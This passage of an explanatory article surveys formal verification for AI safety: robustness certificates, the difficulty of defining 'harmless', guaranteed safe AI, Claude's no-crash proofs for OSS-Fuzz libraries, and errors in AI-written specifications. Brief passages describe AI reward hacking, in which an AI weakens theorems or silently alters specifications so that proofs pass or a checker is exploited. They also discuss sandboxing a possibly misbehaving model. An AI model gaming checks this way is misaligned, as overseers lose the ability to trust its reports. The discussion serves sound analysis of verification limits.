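Lipschitz certification multiplies one sensitivity factor per layer, so the result is usually useless for a deep network. A hundred layers with a factor of 1.1 each give a product of almost 14,000. Hu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it, so each factor stays at 1. The network shifts some of its values one position sideways, up or down to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues proved that, within a common family of convolutions, shifts (with or without a change of sign) are the only ones that preserve all distances.

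Hu and colleagues leave attention out of their design because its sensitivity is hard to limit. Language models depend on attention, so the result doesn't apply to them. They also train their networks in low precision, while their certificates, like most robustness proofs, assume real arithmetic, a mismatch that grows as number formats get shorter. For three much smaller classifiers, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* reports counterexamples to real-arithmetic certificates at radii of up to about 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic.

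### Why "harmless" has no agreed formal definition

Even if a verifier could handle a full-sized language model, someone would still have to specify the property to verify. The theorems by Gross and colleagues apply to any score that a person can define formally, together with a distribution of inputs. Both are obvious when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but neither is obvious when the task is to produce harmless text.

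Whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. A list of cleaning products that people must never mix protects most readers but could help a few to hurt someone. A condition on the text alone can't distinguish between these cases. Someone can also split a dangerous task into questions whose answers are each harmless, so a condition on single answers would miss the harm. People also disagree about which texts are harmful, even when they can read the whole conversation.

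A developer could define "harmful" text as whatever a second network, trained on human judgements, labels as harmful. This definition is precise enough for a proof, but it makes the second network's mistakes part of the property. The proof would show that the language model never produces text that the second network labels as harmful, but the model could still produce harmful text that the second network fails to recognise.

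Local robustness doesn't solve the problem either, because removing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it. In one attempt to describe similar meanings, the safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around sentence embeddings, but these boxes can contain sentences that mean something else.

A language model adds each token it produces to its input and runs again, so a proof about one token doesn't cover an answer of a thousand tokens, much as a proof about one ACAS Xu advisory doesn't cover a whole encounter. If the model can search the web or run programs, the results also become part of its input.

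Some properties of text are easy to formalise, such as containing no password from a given list or following the grammar of a data format. A short program can check these on each answer before anyone sees it, so no proof about the weights is needed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, sees a similar divide in ordinary software. Engineers can define what a correct database does, but the closer a component is to its users, the more its quality depends on demands and tastes that have no formal definition.

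### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to judge an AI by the consequences of its actions in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model

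In the earlier example of a robot and a wall, the world model is the equation for the robot's next position, the specification is that the distance to the wall stays above zero, and the verifier is reachability analysis. For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how each switch affects the voltages, and the specification would set limits on those voltages. The guarantee can be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.

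Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that equally critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they want developers to be responsible for showing that a system is safe. They think developers could plausibly provide such guarantees without making AI uncompetitive.

Andrew Dickson disputed this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson mainly objects that a proof applies to symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need a far more accurate model of it than anyone can build. The dangers that worry people most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can describe precisely enough with equations. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that no one can take. Dickson also doubts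 that AI will remove these limits soon.

One reply to the demand for a perfectly accurate world model is that the model can allow a range of outcomes, as a controller proof does when it allows any gust of wind up to a stated limit. The guarantee then holds as long as reality stays within the range. But to cover how millions of people might react to a message, the range would have to be so wide that almost any action could lead to something unacceptable, and the verifier could approve only an AI that does nearly nothing.

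Another reply is to restrict what the AI may do. This is reasonable for a model that can only set switches on a power grid, because it affects the world through a few channels that engineers understand. A general assistant that talks to the public is not confined to such channels, and restricting models this way would rule out most of what people use language models for.

The results on small controllers support Dickson's view on scale. In the 2026 control competition, no tool proved the spacecraft-docking property for the full set of starting states, although the equations were known and the network was small. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, initially directed by Dalrymple. The three parts are easiest to supply for ordinary software, where the "world" is a processor and an operating system that people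 designed and documented.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All of them are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes libraries, running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures.

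A fuzz test starts from an entry point, a small program that passes its input to part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how these tests became theorems:

1. Anthropic and Theorem turned the outcome that a fuzz test expects into a property of the compiled program. For every input under 64 megabytes, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).
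2. Claude wrote a proof of this property for the proof assistant Rocq.
3. Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks each step, accepted or rejected the proof.

This succeeded for 239 entry points and took a few weeks. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 100 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tested them all. By comparison, the correctness proof of seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years, but it covers everything the kernel's specification requires, not only the absence of crashes.

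According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs come to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. No one will read proofs this long, but no one needs to if the kernel that checks them is sound.

Along the way, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library, that let certain inputs make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. These bugs are strong evidence that the method is useful, because anyone can confirm a bug without trusting the proofs.

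Claude also proved some stronger properties, including that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the format's published standard. It wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of the behavior of CPython, Python's main implementation. To test the description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

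The no-crash proofs assume a program that runs in a single thread, includes all its libraries in one file rather than loading them as it runs, and has a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover faults from defective hardware or any library bugs that none of the tested entry points reach. Where Claude had to patch the code first, the proof applies only to the patched version.

The proofs also apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. A server with an x86 processor runs a different compiled program, which the proofs don't cover, although the bug fixes carry over. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running under Linux, which its developers believe is the first of its kind. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more computers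 use it.

A program can satisfy the no-crash property and still do the wrong thing, as when a file server sends one customer's documents to another and then exits normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for such faults, in which the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, and a proof can't rule them out until someone writes the rule down.

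### Where the work goes when proofs are cheap

When a proof took years, researchers had good reason to think hard about what they were proving. Keles argues that people trusted results such as seL4 partly because researchers had staked their reputations on them and others had reviewed and built on them. Even these systems turned out to have bugs, as Keles notes. AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, by Keles's rough guess, and reviewers cannot keep up. Keles recommends that people state which properties they verified and what the proof assumes, instead of calling software "formally verified".

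*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives a verification company's view of the same shift. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot check whether those definitions match the program or whether the theorem states the intended property.

AI systems can write formal models that are syntactically correct but don't match the program they are supposed to describe. In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database whose servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on its contents. Claude returned essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but matched little of Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, formal models scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

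The second kind of mistake can turn a false statement into a theorem. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI had to formalise the incorrect claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the claim became provable. The swapped distance limits for φ₃ are the same kind of error. Every specially trained system in that benchmark made silent changes of this sort, and the systems that were best at formalising true statements made them most often. In another study, 89.5% of an AI's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

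An AI that is rewarded whenever a proof succeeds can earn the reward by weakening the theorem, which is often easier than finding the bug that makes the proof fail.

Several methods reduce how much people have to review. The work on OSS-Fuzz took its properties from existing tests, so nobody had to invent them. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a program that uses the source code to generate the specification for a translation from Rocq to Lean. This suits tasks where the new program should behave exactly like the old one, but any mistake in the old program carries over.

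Proving facts about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language. The proof still depends on a model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, and Keles considers even this a lot to trust. Developers can test such models by comparing their results with the real machine's on the same inputs, as was done in the Python experiment. These tests can find errors but can't show that there are none.

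A fault in the remaining trusted parts can undo a guarantee even if every proof is right. A programmer who writes at kirancodes.me fuzzed an AI-written version of zlib that came with proofs in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code but did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The three verified distributed systems described earlier showed a similar pattern.

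Murray divided the labour carefully in the work on rounding, developing the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and then personally auditing the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. Rocq cannot check those parts, and they are much shorter than the proofs.

### Proved code from an unproved model

A machine-checked proof is equally valid whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote it, so developers can use an AI to write proofs without first showing that the AI is trustworthy. They do have to trust the checker, because an AI that tries many ways to get a proof accepted might stumble on a bug in the checker's kernel. Keles reports that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this in mind and often validate them with a separate tool called comparator.

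However, the proof covers only one program, not the model that wrote it. Claude's proofs for the 239 entry points are no evidence of how Claude will answer future questions or whether the next program it writes will be safe. They also don't rule out deliberately harmful behaviour in the same program. A library that copies a user's files to a stranger and exits without an error would pass the no-crash test, provided its behaviour stays within what the machine model allows.

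Developers can also verify the software that a model runs inside. Suppose they prove that a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, never opens a network connection. The model then cannot reach the internet through that software, however it behaves. This guarantee doesn't require a definition of "harmless", but it depends on administrators running the verified version with the right settings, and on the proof's model of the machine including every route out. The proof also doesn't restrict what the model writes to users, who may act on its answers.

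A formal proof could also show that the program computing the model's outputs performs every multiplication and addition exactly as the weights and the network's design prescribe. This would close much of the implementation gap, but the verified program will still produce harmful behaviour if the weights encode it.
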